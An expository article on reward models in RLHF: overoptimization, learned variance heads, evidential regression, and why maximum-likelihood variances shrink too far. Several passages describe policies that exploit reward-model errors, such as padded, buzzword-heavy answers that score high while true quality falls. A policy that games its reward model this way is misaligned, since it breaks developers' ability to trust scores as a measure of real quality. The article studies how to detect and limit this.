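# Learned variance outputs of reward models under optimization pressure

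## Reward models, predicted variance and optimization pressure

A reward model is a neural network that scores responses to prompts as a stand-in for human judgment. Developers of large language models use reward models because people cannot grade every response that a training run produces. They collect a limited number of human judgments, train the reward model to predict them, and then train the language model to write responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

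Most reward models output a single number, which doesn't show whether the score is based on thousands of similar examples or is little more than a guess. Some reward models therefore also output a predicted variance, which should be large where the score may be far off. A developer can use the variance to discount doubtful scores while training a language model against them. This protects against bad scores only if the variance stays informative during that training, as the language model changes in whatever way raises its score.

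### Learning a score from comparisons

The usual training data are comparisons: a prompt x, two responses to it, and a record of which one an annotator preferred. To turn choices into scores, developers rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items by paired comparison. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that an annotator prefers y to another response y′ as

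p(y ≻ y′ | x) = sigmoid(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing the average of −log sigmoid(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over the dataset, where y⁺ is the response the annotator chose and y⁻ is the one they rejected. The loss is 0.31 when the chosen response leads by one point and 1.31 when it trails by one point. The network is normally a pretrained language model with a small extra layer, a "head", that converts its internal representation of the text into one number.

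The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the result. The data also don't record how clear each choice was. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that a 51% preference and a 99% preference get the same label, which records only the winner.

### Putting the score to work

The policy is the language model whose responses the reward model scores. The simplest way to improve its output is best-of-n sampling, which requires no further training. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. A larger n means stronger selection, which researchers quantify with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For best-of-n,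 the KL divergence equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for 16 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. Past the first few samples, each tenfold increase in n adds about 2.3.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In each round the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) or GRPO (group relative policy optimization) makes the high-scoring ones more probable. To keep the policy from wandering too far from its starting point π_ref, developers usually add a KL penalty, so that the policy π maximizes

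E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference policy π_ref. The optimal policy gives each response y a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). If one response scores a point higher than another, its relative probability is multiplied by about 7 when β is 0.5 and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. The increase is the same whether the extra point comes from a better response or from an error by the reward model.

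More samples, more training steps and a smaller β all increase the optimization pressure, which is how strongly the process favors high-scoring responses.

### Overoptimization

Measuring how real quality changes as optimization pressure rises would take thousands of new human judgments at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this with a synthetic design that later researchers have reused. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true measure of quality. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as the winner. On most of these labels they trained smaller reward models, the proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n and by PPO,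 and checked the results against the gold model throughout.

The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, peaked and then fell. Overoptimization means raising a reward model's score further with no gain in real quality, or with a loss. Gao and colleagues found that simple curves fit the gold score well. Best-of-n followed d(a − b·d) and reinforcement learning followed d(a − b·log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and the constants a and b depend on the proxy's size and training data. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and further selection makes the chosen responses worse on average. The researchers chose the best-of-n form using data from only up to 1,000 samples, then tested it on up to 60,000.

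Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. In these runs, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the KL penalty worked like stopping the training early. The researchers warned that this result could be sensitive to their settings.

Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall in gold score to responses unlike those in the training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better among the training examples, the proxy may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the point where length helps. Independent noise would not explain the fall if the proxy's score were the gold score plus that noise, with both the gold score and the noise normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score would then still raise the gold score on average. If the gold score and the noise had equal variances, each extra point of proxy score would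 bring half a point of gold on average.

An error can also be large and do no damage. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is still correct, so best-of-n selects the same response as it would with the true scores. Errors do harm when they differ between responses and favor the ones that optimization reaches. A single accuracy figure for a reward model cannot show which responses have bad scores, which is the argument for attaching a separate variance to each response.

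The models of 2022 were small and weak by current standards, but the problem also occurs in newer ones. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter policy trained against a generative reward model of the same size. A generative reward model is a language model that acts as a judge, and this one wrote out its reasoning. The policy was also given a gold rating, a reference measure that may not match what people would think of the responses. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating by its own reward model rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502. The two ratings are on separate scales, so only their directions can be compared.

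Collecting more comparisons helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the 2022 design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score that best-of-n could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number. In their theory, the useful amount of KL divergence grows with the logarithm itself, so ten times as many comparisons raise it by only about 2.3 units, the same amount of divergence that a tenfold increase in n adds.

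### A second output for the variance

A variance head is a small addition to a reward model. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024), the head takes in the last hidden state, a vector that the language model computes from the prompt and response, and outputs a mean μ and the logarithm of a standard deviation σ. Using the logarithm guarantees that σ is positive. The labels are numerical ratings of attributes such as helpfulness and coherence, and each attribute gets its own mean and variance.

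Training treats each label y as a draw from a normal distribution with the predicted mean and variance, and makes the observed labels as probable as possible. Taking the negative logarithm of the normal density and dropping a constant leaves the Gaussian likelihood loss:

L = ½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / 2σ².

As σ grows, the fraction shrinks, which reduces the penalty for a wrong mean, but the logarithm grows, which raises the loss even when the mean is right. Suppose the mean misses the label by 2 points. The loss is 2.0 with σ at 1, 1.19 with σ at 2, and 1.51 with σ at 4. For a single label, the loss is lowest when σ equals the size of the miss. For a group of responses that the network treats alike, it is lowest when the variance equals the average squared miss over the group.

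The variance head is not trained on correct variances. It learns only from the errors of the predicted mean on the training labels, which can come from label noise (spread in the labels that more data would not remove) or model uncertainty (error that more data would remove). The loss also requires a numerical label y, which comparisons do not supply, so reward models that learn a variance from comparisons need a different likelihood. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) obtains one by averaging the Bradley-Terry formula over two normal distributions of scores.

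Researchers have put a predicted variance, or some other measure of uncertainty in its place, to four main uses:

- Penalty: subtract an amount that grows with the variance from the score, and let the policy maximize what is left.
- Filter: discard the examples with high variance and train on the rest. Lou and colleagues kept the half of their response pairs with lower uncertainty.
- Threshold: leave scores alone up to a cutoff in the variance, and penalize only the responses above it.
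- Down-weighting: keep every response, but let those with high variance change the policy less.

The last of these is easiest to see in GRPO, which takes a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang et al., 2026) gives an example with four responses to a request for a brief and practical tip. The reward model gives 8 to a short, useful response and 20 to one that is long, heavily formatted and full of buzzwords. The group average is 9, so the normalized scores are −0.15 for the useful response and +1.66 for the padded one, and the update pushes the policy toward padding.

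Their remedy multiplies each of these values by S/(S + N), where S estimates how much the responses in the group really differ in quality and N is the noise variance for that response. If N is nine times S, the value shrinks to a tenth of its original size. Pan and colleagues derive N from the width of a prediction interval, without a variance head. They tested how well N identifies unreliable scores on fixed datasets, but did not report a reinforcement learning run.

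All four uses require the predicted variance to be accurate for the particular response. In an invented example where the penalty is half the variance, response A scores 3.0 with a variance of 4, and response B scores 2.5 with a variance of 0.6. The penalty lowers A to 1.0 and B to 2.2, so B is chosen, which is the right result if A's score was a fluke. If the head had predicted a variance of 0.4 for A, A would have kept a score of 2.8 and been chosen instead. More generally, Hahami and colleagues state that the variance term is useful only if it tracks the reward model's true uncertainty.

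### Three tests of trust

Trusting a predicted variance can mean three different things, each harder to achieve than the one before.

The mildest claim is that the predicted variance matches the size of the errors on data like the training data. Among held-out responses with a predicted variance near 0.25, the squared errors should average about 0.25. This is calibration in the ordinary sense, and a developer can check it easily by setting aside some labelled examples. However, the claim covers only averages over responses that nobody has yet selected or trained for a high score.

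During training, a policy moves away from responses like those in the reward model's training data. A stricter test is therefore whether the variance is larger where the mean is wrong on unfamiliar inputs. Requiring the variance to match the size of the error exactly would be demanding, and for most purposes it is enough that inaccurately scored responses get higher variances than accurately scored ones. Good calibration on held-out data is weak evidence that they will, because no training label showed the variance head what to output for unfamiliar responses.

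The strictest test applies the same requirement to responses chosen for their high penalized scores. This selection removes responses whose inflated scores came with a large variance and keeps those whose inflated scores came with a small one. Suppose that one response in 1,000 combines a badly inflated score with a small variance. Such responses would barely affect an average over held-out data. But a best-of-16 sample would include at least one 1.6% of the time, and a best-of-1,000 sample 63% of the time, and when one is present it will probably win. A random sample of the policy's responses is therefore weak evidence about the winners. People or a gold model have to judge the winners themselves, and do so again as optimization pressure increases.

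## What a predicted variance measures

A variance head learns from errors caused by both label noise, such as disagreement between annotators, and model uncertainty, such as a wrong average for a kind of response that the reward model has rarely seen. Developers discount uncertain scores mainly to guard against wrong averages, so it matters whether a variance head outputs label noise or model uncertainty.

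### The law of total variance

Let x stand for a prompt together with a response, and Y for the label that an annotator gives it. Suppose that many reward models fit the training data about equally well, each with its own parameters θ and its own mean and variance for Y. Picking one of these models at random, in proportion to its plausibility, and then drawing a label from it gives a total variance of

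Var[Y | x] = Var_θ(E[Y | x, θ]) + E_θ(Var[Y | x, θ]).

The term Var_θ(E[Y | x, θ]) measures how far apart the models' means are, which is model uncertainty. The term E_θ(Var[Y | x, θ]) averages the variances that the models predict, which is label noise. If two equally plausible models predict means of 4 and 8, each with a variance of 1, the total variance is 5. Of this, 1 is label noise and 4 is model uncertainty, which would disappear once more labels ruled out one of the models.

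Training with the Gaussian likelihood loss produces a single model, so there is no spread between means to measure. Write f(x) for the true average label and s²(x) for the label noise. If the model predicts a mean of μ(x), its average squared miss is

s²(x) + (f(x) − μ(x))²,

and the loss is lowest when the predicted variance equals this sum. The loss falls further as the mean approaches f(x). With enough data and a flexible enough network, the mean reaches f(x), the squared error of the mean vanishes, and the best predicted variance is the label noise s²(x) alone. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019) draw the same conclusion in *Deep Evidential Regression*, where they describe a network trained with this loss as oblivious to its model uncertainty.

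### A contested response and an unfamiliar one

Two hypothetical cases show how this affects a penalty. In both, annotators rate responses from 0 to 10, and the developer subtracts half the predicted variance from each score.

The contested response has 10,000 ratings in the training data. Half of the annotators gave it 2 and half gave it 8, so the average is 5 and the label noise is 9. The standard error of that average is only 0.03, so there is almost no model uncertainty. An ideal variance head outputs 9, and the penalty lowers the score from 5 to 0.5.

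The unfamiliar response resembles nothing in the training data. Every annotator would give it 3, but the reward model predicts a mean of 7. No training label constrains the predicted variance for this response, so it depends on how the network extrapolates. If the predicted variance is 0.5, the penalized score is 6.75, and the policy moves toward a response that every annotator would dislike.

Better extrapolation would not solve the problem, because the true label noise for the unfamiliar response is zero. A variance head that generalized perfectly would output zero and remove the penalty.

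Some developers may want to penalize contested responses anyway, for example to avoid answers that half of their users would hate. Such a penalty reflects a decision about how to weigh people's conflicting preferences, and it doesn't protect the policy from the reward model's mistakes.

### Do scores contain label noise at all?

When the labels are comparisons, researchers disagree about where the noise belongs. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework from ETH Zurich for comparing uncertainty methods in reward models, attributes all of it to the comparison. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator's choice is a random draw with probability p, and its variance is p(1 − p), which is largest when annotators split evenly. The scores that determine p are fixed, so an even split means that the two responses have equal scores, not that either score is noisy. On this assumption, all uncertainty about a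 score is model uncertainty, and a variance head has no label noise in the score to learn.

The rival assumption, which *RewardUQ* attributes to Lou and colleagues among others, is that each score is drawn from a normal distribution and the annotator compares the two draws. Averaging over the draws pulls the predicted probabilities toward 50%. If one response leads by three points on average, the predicted probability that it is preferred is 95% without noise, but about 82% if each score has a variance of 4. A noiseless lead of 1.5 points also gives 82%, so the split of votes on this one pair can't show which assumption is right.

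Even under the rival assumption, the variance describes the spread of human judgments. *RewardUQ* classes variance heads as measures of label noise, as does *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty methods for language models. The survey associates model uncertainty with Bayesian reward models instead.

However, researchers also treat the variance as a warning that a response is unfamiliar. Lou and colleagues subtitled their paper "Teaching Reward Models to Know What is Unknown". Zhang and colleagues list a reinforcement learning penalty based on the variance from Lou and colleagues' reward model among methods meant to stop policies from exploiting a reward model's errors. The variance may happen to be high on some unfamiliar responses, but the loss does not train it to be.

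### Misfit in a network of limited capacity

The argument above against variance heads assumes that the network is flexible enough for its mean to reach f(x). If it isn't, the squared error of the mean never falls to zero, and the best predicted variance includes that error.

Suppose that a reward model cannot distinguish correct proofs from subtly flawed ones. Annotators all give 8 to the correct proofs and 2 to the flawed ones, and the training data contain equal numbers of each. The network's best prediction is then a mean of 5 and a variance of 9 for every proof. These are the same outputs as for the contested response, although here the annotators agree completely. The high variance is a useful warning in this case, because each proof's predicted score is off by three points.

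*Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* (Abbas, Sokota et al., 2020) uses the term "model inadequacy" for error that a more capable network would remove but more data would not. In the law of total variance, this error falls in the label-noise term, because all the candidate models have a similar misfit and each adds it to its predicted variance.

They tested the idea on the noiseless curve y = x + sin(4x) + sin(13x), using 5,000 training points with x between −1 and 2. They trained networks of three sizes and compared the learned variance with several measures of model uncertainty, including the disagreement within an ensemble. The largest network fitted the curve well, but the two smaller ones could not, and their learned variance was high where their predictions were wrong. Ensemble members tended to fit the same wrong curve, so their disagreement did little to indicate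 the error.

A later experiment used Acrobot, a simulated control task loosely based on a gymnast swinging on a high bar. An agent learned to predict how the system would move and used these predictions to plan several steps ahead. When the predictive network had too few hidden units, planning with it badly damaged the agent's learning. Giving less weight to predictions with a high learned variance prevented the damage. Even with only four hidden units in the network, the agent eventually performed as well as one that didn't plan, and did so with less experience. Weighting by ensemble disagreement worked at first but failed later in training, presumably because the ensemble's members had converged on similar errors. Combining the learned variance with the ensemble variance tracked the actual squared error better than using either alone.

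These results support using a variance head to detect errors on familiar kinds of input. On the test curve, the learned variance matched the errors reliably only within the range of the training data. The Acrobot network also kept training on the agent's latest experience, so new behavior soon became training data. A reward model that stays fixed while the policy changes does not learn from the new behavior. It is also unclear how much misfit remains in reward models built on large language models, which have far more capacity than a network with four hidden units.

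### Deep evidential regression

The usual loss trains a network to estimate label noise, but a different loss might also train it to estimate the uncertainty that comes from gaps in its training data. The best-known attempt for numerical labels is deep evidential regression, which Amini and colleagues designed to estimate both kinds of uncertainty with a single network instead of an ensemble, and without training on examples of unfamiliar inputs.

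The network outputs four numbers, γ, ν, α and β, in place of a mean and a variance. Together they describe a probability distribution over the possible means and variances of the label. The variance σ² follows an inverse-gamma distribution with parameters α and β, and the mean follows a normal distribution centered on γ with variance σ²/ν. Three quantities follow:

- The prediction is γ.
- The label noise is β/(α − 1).
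- The model uncertainty is β/(ν(α − 1)), which is the label noise divided by ν.

The parameter ν works like a count of imaginary observations behind the predicted mean. If the label noise is 2, a ν of 10 gives a model uncertainty of 0.2, and a ν of 0.5 gives 4.

The training loss compares these four numbers with a single label y. Averaging over all possible means and variances gives a Student-t distribution for y, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal. It is centered on γ, with 2α degrees of freedom and a squared width of β(1 + ν)/(να). The main part of the loss is the negative logarithm of this density at y. Amini and colleagues add a penalty of λ · |y − γ| · (2ν + α), which pushes down the claimed evidence when the prediction is wrong. They report that setting λ to zero makes the network overconfident and that a large λ inflates its uncertainty.

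In the demonstration, the network learned the curve y = x³ from noisy points with x between −4 and 4. The model uncertainty was low in that range and grew outside it, as it should. On nine standard regression datasets, the method matched or beat ensembles and another sampling method on likelihood, in about a quarter to a third of the computing time. A better estimate of the total variance improves likelihood, but likelihood doesn't measure whether the method divided that total correctly between label noise and model uncertainty.

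### The split that the loss leaves open

Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, showed that the loss does not determine this division. The parameters ν and β affect the Student-t distribution only through its width, so a change in one can cancel a change in the other. The following values, calculated here for α = 2, all give exactly the same distribution for the label:

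| ν | β | Label noise | Model uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.94 | 5.94 | 0.06 | 6 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 5.94 | 6 |

The likelihood part of the loss is the same for all of these rows, so only the penalty separates them, and it favors a smaller ν whatever the data. Training taken to its limit would classify nearly all of the variance as model uncertainty, even for a contested response with 10,000 ratings.

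Meinert and colleagues investigated why the cubic example looked right by repeating it 50 times and following the parameters through training. The penalty pushes ν down in proportion to the current error, so ν drops fastest where the network is slow to fit the curve. This push weakens as the errors shrink, so the first few passes over the data largely determine the final ν. The output called model uncertainty therefore mostly reflects how quickly the network learned each region. The method also underestimated the label noise. Its estimate of the standard deviation peaked at about 0.7, but the true value was 3 everywhere.

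They conclude that the method is a heuristic that often gives reasonable results, and that only relative differences in its output are meaningful. They also found that when the noise level varies between inputs, the estimate of model uncertainty includes some of the label noise. For a reward model, that would again mean penalizing contested responses. *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) reports that the training signal also shrinks to zero for examples in a region of high uncertainty, so the network stops learning from them, and proposes an extra penalty term to fix this.

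### Why single labels are not enough

A more general obstacle would remain even if a better formula repaired these faults. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) explain it with a coin in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*. A learner sees some tosses and outputs a distribution over the coin's probability of heads, which should be wide after a few tosses and narrow after many. Several methods train such a learner by averaging an ordinary loss over its output distribution. With the standard losses, spreading probability over several values always gives a higher loss than putting all of it on their average. The lowest loss therefore comes from complete certainty that the probability is 75%, whether the learner has seen three heads in four tosses or three million heads in four million tosses.

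The usual remedy is a penalty, weighted by λ, for moving away from a uniform distribution. The reported uncertainty then depends heavily on λ. Bengs and colleagues simulated a fair coin and measured the spread of the best output on a scale from 0, for complete certainty, to about 10, for a uniform distribution. After ten tosses, the spread was 0 with a λ of 0.00001, 7.4 with a λ of 0.1, and almost 10 with a λ of 10. More tosses reduced the spread at the larger settings, but with a λ of 10 it was still 4.9 after 100,000 tosses.

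No choice of loss fully solves this problem. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads on the next toss, and so does a trick coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. Any loss that scores a report against one toss therefore gives that report the same expected loss for either coin, so the same reports are best for both. The fair coin corresponds to the contested response, and the trick coin to a response on which all annotators would agree, but in a direction the reward model cannot predict.

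Repeated labels for the same response would help, since two tosses of the trick coin always match and two tosses of the fair coin match only half the time. But machine learning datasets often have just one label per input, and even repeated labels cover only the responses that someone has labelled.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) gave a more formal version in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*. For ordinary probabilities, losses such as squared error have the property that a forecaster minimizes the expected loss by reporting its actual belief. They proved that, under fairly broad conditions, no loss that compares a distribution over distributions with single labels has this property. The loss used in deep evidential regression meets their conditions. They concluded that estimating model uncertainty requires a prior, an assumption made before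 seeing the data, and that the choice of prior affects the estimate.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, analyzed what many of these methods learn instead, mainly for classification. In a common version, the ideal output is the belief a Bayesian would hold after seeing 1/λ labels for each input. If λ is 0.01, the network is trained to act as if it had seen 100 labels for each input, whatever the dataset's size. Shen and colleagues argue that such methods are better understood as detectors of unfamiliar inputs, and that they can detect these inputs well even when their uncertainty estimates are poor.

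How accurate a predicted variance must be depends on its use. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) point out in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* that detecting unfamiliar inputs requires only a ranking from less to more uncertain. Their theory and experiments indicate that the uncertainty values from evidential deep learning methods do not faithfully measure model uncertainty. A developer who discards the most uncertain half of a dataset needs only the ranking, but one who subtracts the variance from the score also needs its size to be right, or has to tune the strength of the penalty by experiment.

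A single network can estimate uncertainty better if its training includes information that single labels lack. Shen and colleagues obtained this information from the bootstrap, which trains several models on resampled versions of the data and measures how much they differ. They then trained one evidential network to reproduce the results. This network outperformed existing evidential methods on tasks that depend on good uncertainty estimates, but the developer must train the additional models first.

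## Why maximum likelihood makes predicted variances too small

With a limited dataset, a variance head usually outputs less than the variance of the label noise, which would be its best output with unlimited data and a flexible network. The head learns from the predicted mean's errors on the training labels, and training makes those errors smaller than the mean's errors on new labels.

### The gradient in the variance

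Write r = y − μ for the residual, the gap between a label and the predicted mean. The Gaussian likelihood loss for one label is ½ log σ² + r²/2σ², and its derivative with respect to the variance is

∂L/∂σ² = (σ² − r²) / 2σ⁴.

The derivative is negative when the variance is below r² and positive when it is above, so gradient descent moves the variance toward the squared residual of that label. At σ² = r² the loss equals log |r| + ½, which is 0.5 for a residual of 1, −1.8 for a residual of 0.1 and −4.1 for a residual of 0.01. Each tenfold reduction in the residual lowers the loss by another 2.3, without limit. Squared error can't fall below zero, so shrinking residuals that are already small reduces it very little.

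If the residual is zero, the derivative becomes 1/2σ², which is positive for every variance. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, point out that the variance then falls toward zero at an accelerating rate, because the derivative grows as the variance shrinks. For a head that outputs log σ, like the one in Lou and colleagues' reward model, the derivative with respect to log σ is 1 − r²/σ², which stays at 1 when the residual is zero. Plain gradient descent then lowers log σ by the same amount at each step, so the variance shrinks exponentially.

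### A least-squares example

The effect can be large in linear regression. Suppose that 100 labels have a noise variance of 1, and that a linear model with 60 parameters can represent the true relationship. On average, a least-squares fit also fits 60 of the 100 units of squared noise in the labels, so the squared residuals average 0.4. A single variance fitted by maximum likelihood would therefore be about 0.4.

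Fresh labels for the same 100 inputs have squared errors that average 1.6. Of this, 1 comes from the noise in the fresh labels and 0.6 from the old noise that the fit absorbed. The reported variance is four times too small. With n labels and p parameters, the shortfall is a factor of (n + p)/(n − p), which grows quickly as p approaches n:

| Parameters | Squared residual in training | Squared error on fresh labels | Shortfall |
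|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.2 times |
| 60 | 0.40 | 1.60 | 4 times |
| 90 | 0.10 | 1.90 | 19 times |
| 99 | 0.01 | 1.99 | 199 times |

With 100 parameters, the fit passes through every label and the fitted variance is zero.

Statisticians usually correct for this by dividing the sum of squared residuals by n − p instead of n. Here that gives 40/40 = 1, which matches the label noise but is still below the full error of 1.6. Neural networks have no equally simple correction, because a network's parameter count is a poor measure of how much noise it has fit.

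The shortfall also differs between inputs. The leverage h of an input, a number between 0 and 1, measures how strongly its own label pulls the fit. With a noise variance of 1, the expected squared residual is 1 − h in training and 1 + h on a fresh label. Unusual inputs have high leverage because few other labels constrain the fit near them. An input with a leverage of 0.9 has an expected squared residual of 0.1 in training and 1.9 on a fresh label. For an input with a leverage of 0.3, the figures are 0.7 and 1.3. A variance head that learned the training residuals perfectly would predict a lower variance for the first input, even though its expected error on a fresh label is larger.

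### Networks that fit every label

Large neural networks often have enough capacity to fit every training label, noise included. Jordahn and colleagues trained networks with a mean and a variance output on molecular properties, the ages of people in photographs and two tabular datasets. On the photographs, networks trained with the standard loss had an average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) of 27.4 on test data. Multiplying all the predicted variances by one constant, fitted on held-out data, reduced it to 3.4. A gap of that size means the original variances were roughly 50 times too small. The gap was even larger for nine of the ten molecular properties.

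A constant multiplier doesn't change which inputs have the higher variances, so its success suggests that the networks often ranked the inputs correctly even though the predicted variances were much too small. Jordahn and colleagues confirmed this by checking whether the errors were smaller where the predicted variance was low. The reversal in the leverage example is a risk, but it was not the usual outcome in their experiments. For four of the molecular properties, however, the jointly trained networks predicted nearly the same variance for every molecule, so rescaling could not make those variances informative.

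### Unstable training

Variance collapse can also disrupt training. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2018), in *Student-t Variational Autoencoder for Robust Density Estimation*, studied variational autoencoders, which compress each data point into a few numbers and then use them to predict a mean and a variance for the original data. On a network traffic dataset with clusters of nearly identical points, the training loss was erratic and jumped sharply at the 983rd pass over the data. The increase came mainly from points whose predicted variance was almost zero.

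The loss jumps because it divides the squared error by twice the predicted variance. With a predicted standard deviation of 0.001, a miss of 0.001 adds 0.5 to the loss, but a miss of 0.01 adds 50. Every update shifts the predicted means slightly, including those for points outside the current batch, and that is enough to cause the jump. Stirn and Knowles (2021) add in *Variational Variance* that the updates to the mean are also divided by the variance. As the mean improves, its updates get larger, when they should get smaller for training to settle.

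Takahashi and colleagues argue that tuning the optimizer can't solve a problem that comes from the loss. They varied the batch size and the learning rate on the traffic data, and no setting did as well as switching to a loss based on a Student-t distribution instead of a normal one. The Student-t distribution has heavier tails, so large misses are penalized much less. The new loss improved the test likelihood on three of five datasets and made little difference on the other two, where training had already been stable.

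The Student-t loss makes training steadier, but it doesn't remove the incentive to predict a tiny variance. When the residual is zero, the Student-t density at the label is inversely proportional to the predicted width, so the loss falls without limit as the width shrinks.

### Two regularization strengths

Regularization is the standard protection against overfitting. It adds a penalty to the loss that favors simpler functions, often in proportion to the sum of the squared network weights. A model that predicts a variance has two functions to regularize, and Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, mapped what happens when the strength of each penalty changes. They used one network with weights θ for the mean and another with weights φ for the precision, which is 1/σ². The two networks together minimize

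ρ · L + (1 − ρ) · [γ‖θ‖² + (1 − γ)‖φ‖²],

where L is the average likelihood loss. The number ρ sets the weight of the data against the penalties, and ρ = 1 is pure maximum likelihood. The number γ divides the penalty between the networks. At γ = 1 all of it falls on the mean, and at γ = 0 all of it falls on the precision.

Plotting ρ against γ gives a map with five regions, which Wong-Toi and colleagues call a phase diagram, by analogy with the maps that physicists draw of solids, liquids and gases:

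| Setting | Mean | Predicted variance |
|---|---|---|
| ρ near 0 | Constant | Constant, whatever the data |
| Moderate ρ, γ near 1 | Almost flat | Adapts to the large residuals |
| ρ near 1, or γ near 0 | Passes through the labels | Almost zero |
| High ρ, γ near 1 | Held back by its penalty | Matches the squared residual of each label |
| A narrow band in between | Follows the trend | Follows the noise level |

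In the third row the mean overfits, which is the collapse described above, and in the fourth row the variance overfits. Its average size is right on the training data, but it fits the noise in individual labels. The boundaries between some regions are sharp, so a small change in the penalties can turn a model that fits every label into one that predicts a flat line and treats all variation as noise.

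To show that the pattern doesn't depend on a particular network, the researchers used a technique from statistical physics called field theory, replacing both networks with arbitrary smooth functions and penalizing their slopes. They proved that pure maximum likelihood has no solution in this setting. At an optimum, every residual must be zero and the variance must equal the squared residual. The variance would then also be zero, which is impossible for a normal distribution.

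They tested the map on simulated curves with 64 points each and on four standard datasets (concrete strength, house prices, power plant output and yacht drag). On each, they trained networks at 22 values of ρ and 22 values of γ, six times. The networks were small, and on three of the four standard datasets they trained for 500,000 passes over the data. The regions had similar shapes on every dataset and also appeared in numerical solutions of the field theory. The good band always crossed the diagonal ρ = 1 − γ, so a developer can search along that line instead of over the whole square.

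They compared this diagonal search with β-NLL, a reweighted version of the likelihood loss, on the same data and on about 10 million examples from a climate simulation. β-NLL failed badly on several datasets in the 2023 results, but its results are much better in an extended version of the paper, *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues, 2025). There, its mean squared error on house prices is 0.32, against 1.22 for the diagonal search. The labels were scaled to a variance of 1, so 1.22 is no better than predicting the average price for every house. The diagonal search still predicted the size of the errors more accurately on all five real datasets.

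The 2023 paper also gives a reason not to judge such models by average calibration alone. Along the diagonal, the models with the best average calibration were often those in the first row of the table, which had ignored the data. A model that predicts the same mean and variance for every input can be calibrated on average, but its variance doesn't show which predictions to distrust.

### What the remedies fix and leave

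The simplest remedy is a variance floor, a minimum value for the predicted variance. With a floor of 0.01, the loss can't fall below −2.3, so training has a well-defined goal and a small error can't cause an enormous loss. But if the predicted mean fits every label, training still pushes every variance down to the floor, and the variance output is then a constant that the developer chose in advance.

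A prior on the variance acts like a softer floor. Takahashi and colleagues tried one that adds b/σ² to the loss, which makes the best variance for a single label r² + 2b, the squared residual plus a constant. Neither of their main settings worked well because their data were scaled to a variance of 1. With b at 1, the optimal variance was always at least 2, and the model fitted the data poorly. With b at 0.001, the minimum was 0.002, and training on the difficult datasets was about as unstable as without the prior.

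Stirn and Knowles use more flexible priors, some of which the network learns during training. Every label has its own precision, and so its own prior term. Unlike in most Bayesian models, then, more data doesn't eventually outweigh the prior, and a badly chosen one will distort the variances however large the dataset becomes.

Regularizing the mean and variance functions separately can keep both from overfitting. The 2025 paper proves that penalizing only one of them leaves the loss with no lower bound. Its proof that a solution exists with both penalties also assumes a minimum variance, because a penalty on slopes is zero for any constant variance, however small. The main practical drawback is tuning. Even the diagonal search requires training many models, which is expensive when each one is a large language model.

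Some methods change how the two outputs share a network. In *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2023) let the variance head use the network's internal features but not alter them, and they remove the variance from the updates to the mean. The mean is then provably as accurate as it would be without a variance head. But this doesn't prevent collapse, because the variance is still fitted to training residuals. When Jordahn and colleagues applied the method to the photographs, the test score before rescaling was 104, compared with 27.4 for the standard loss.

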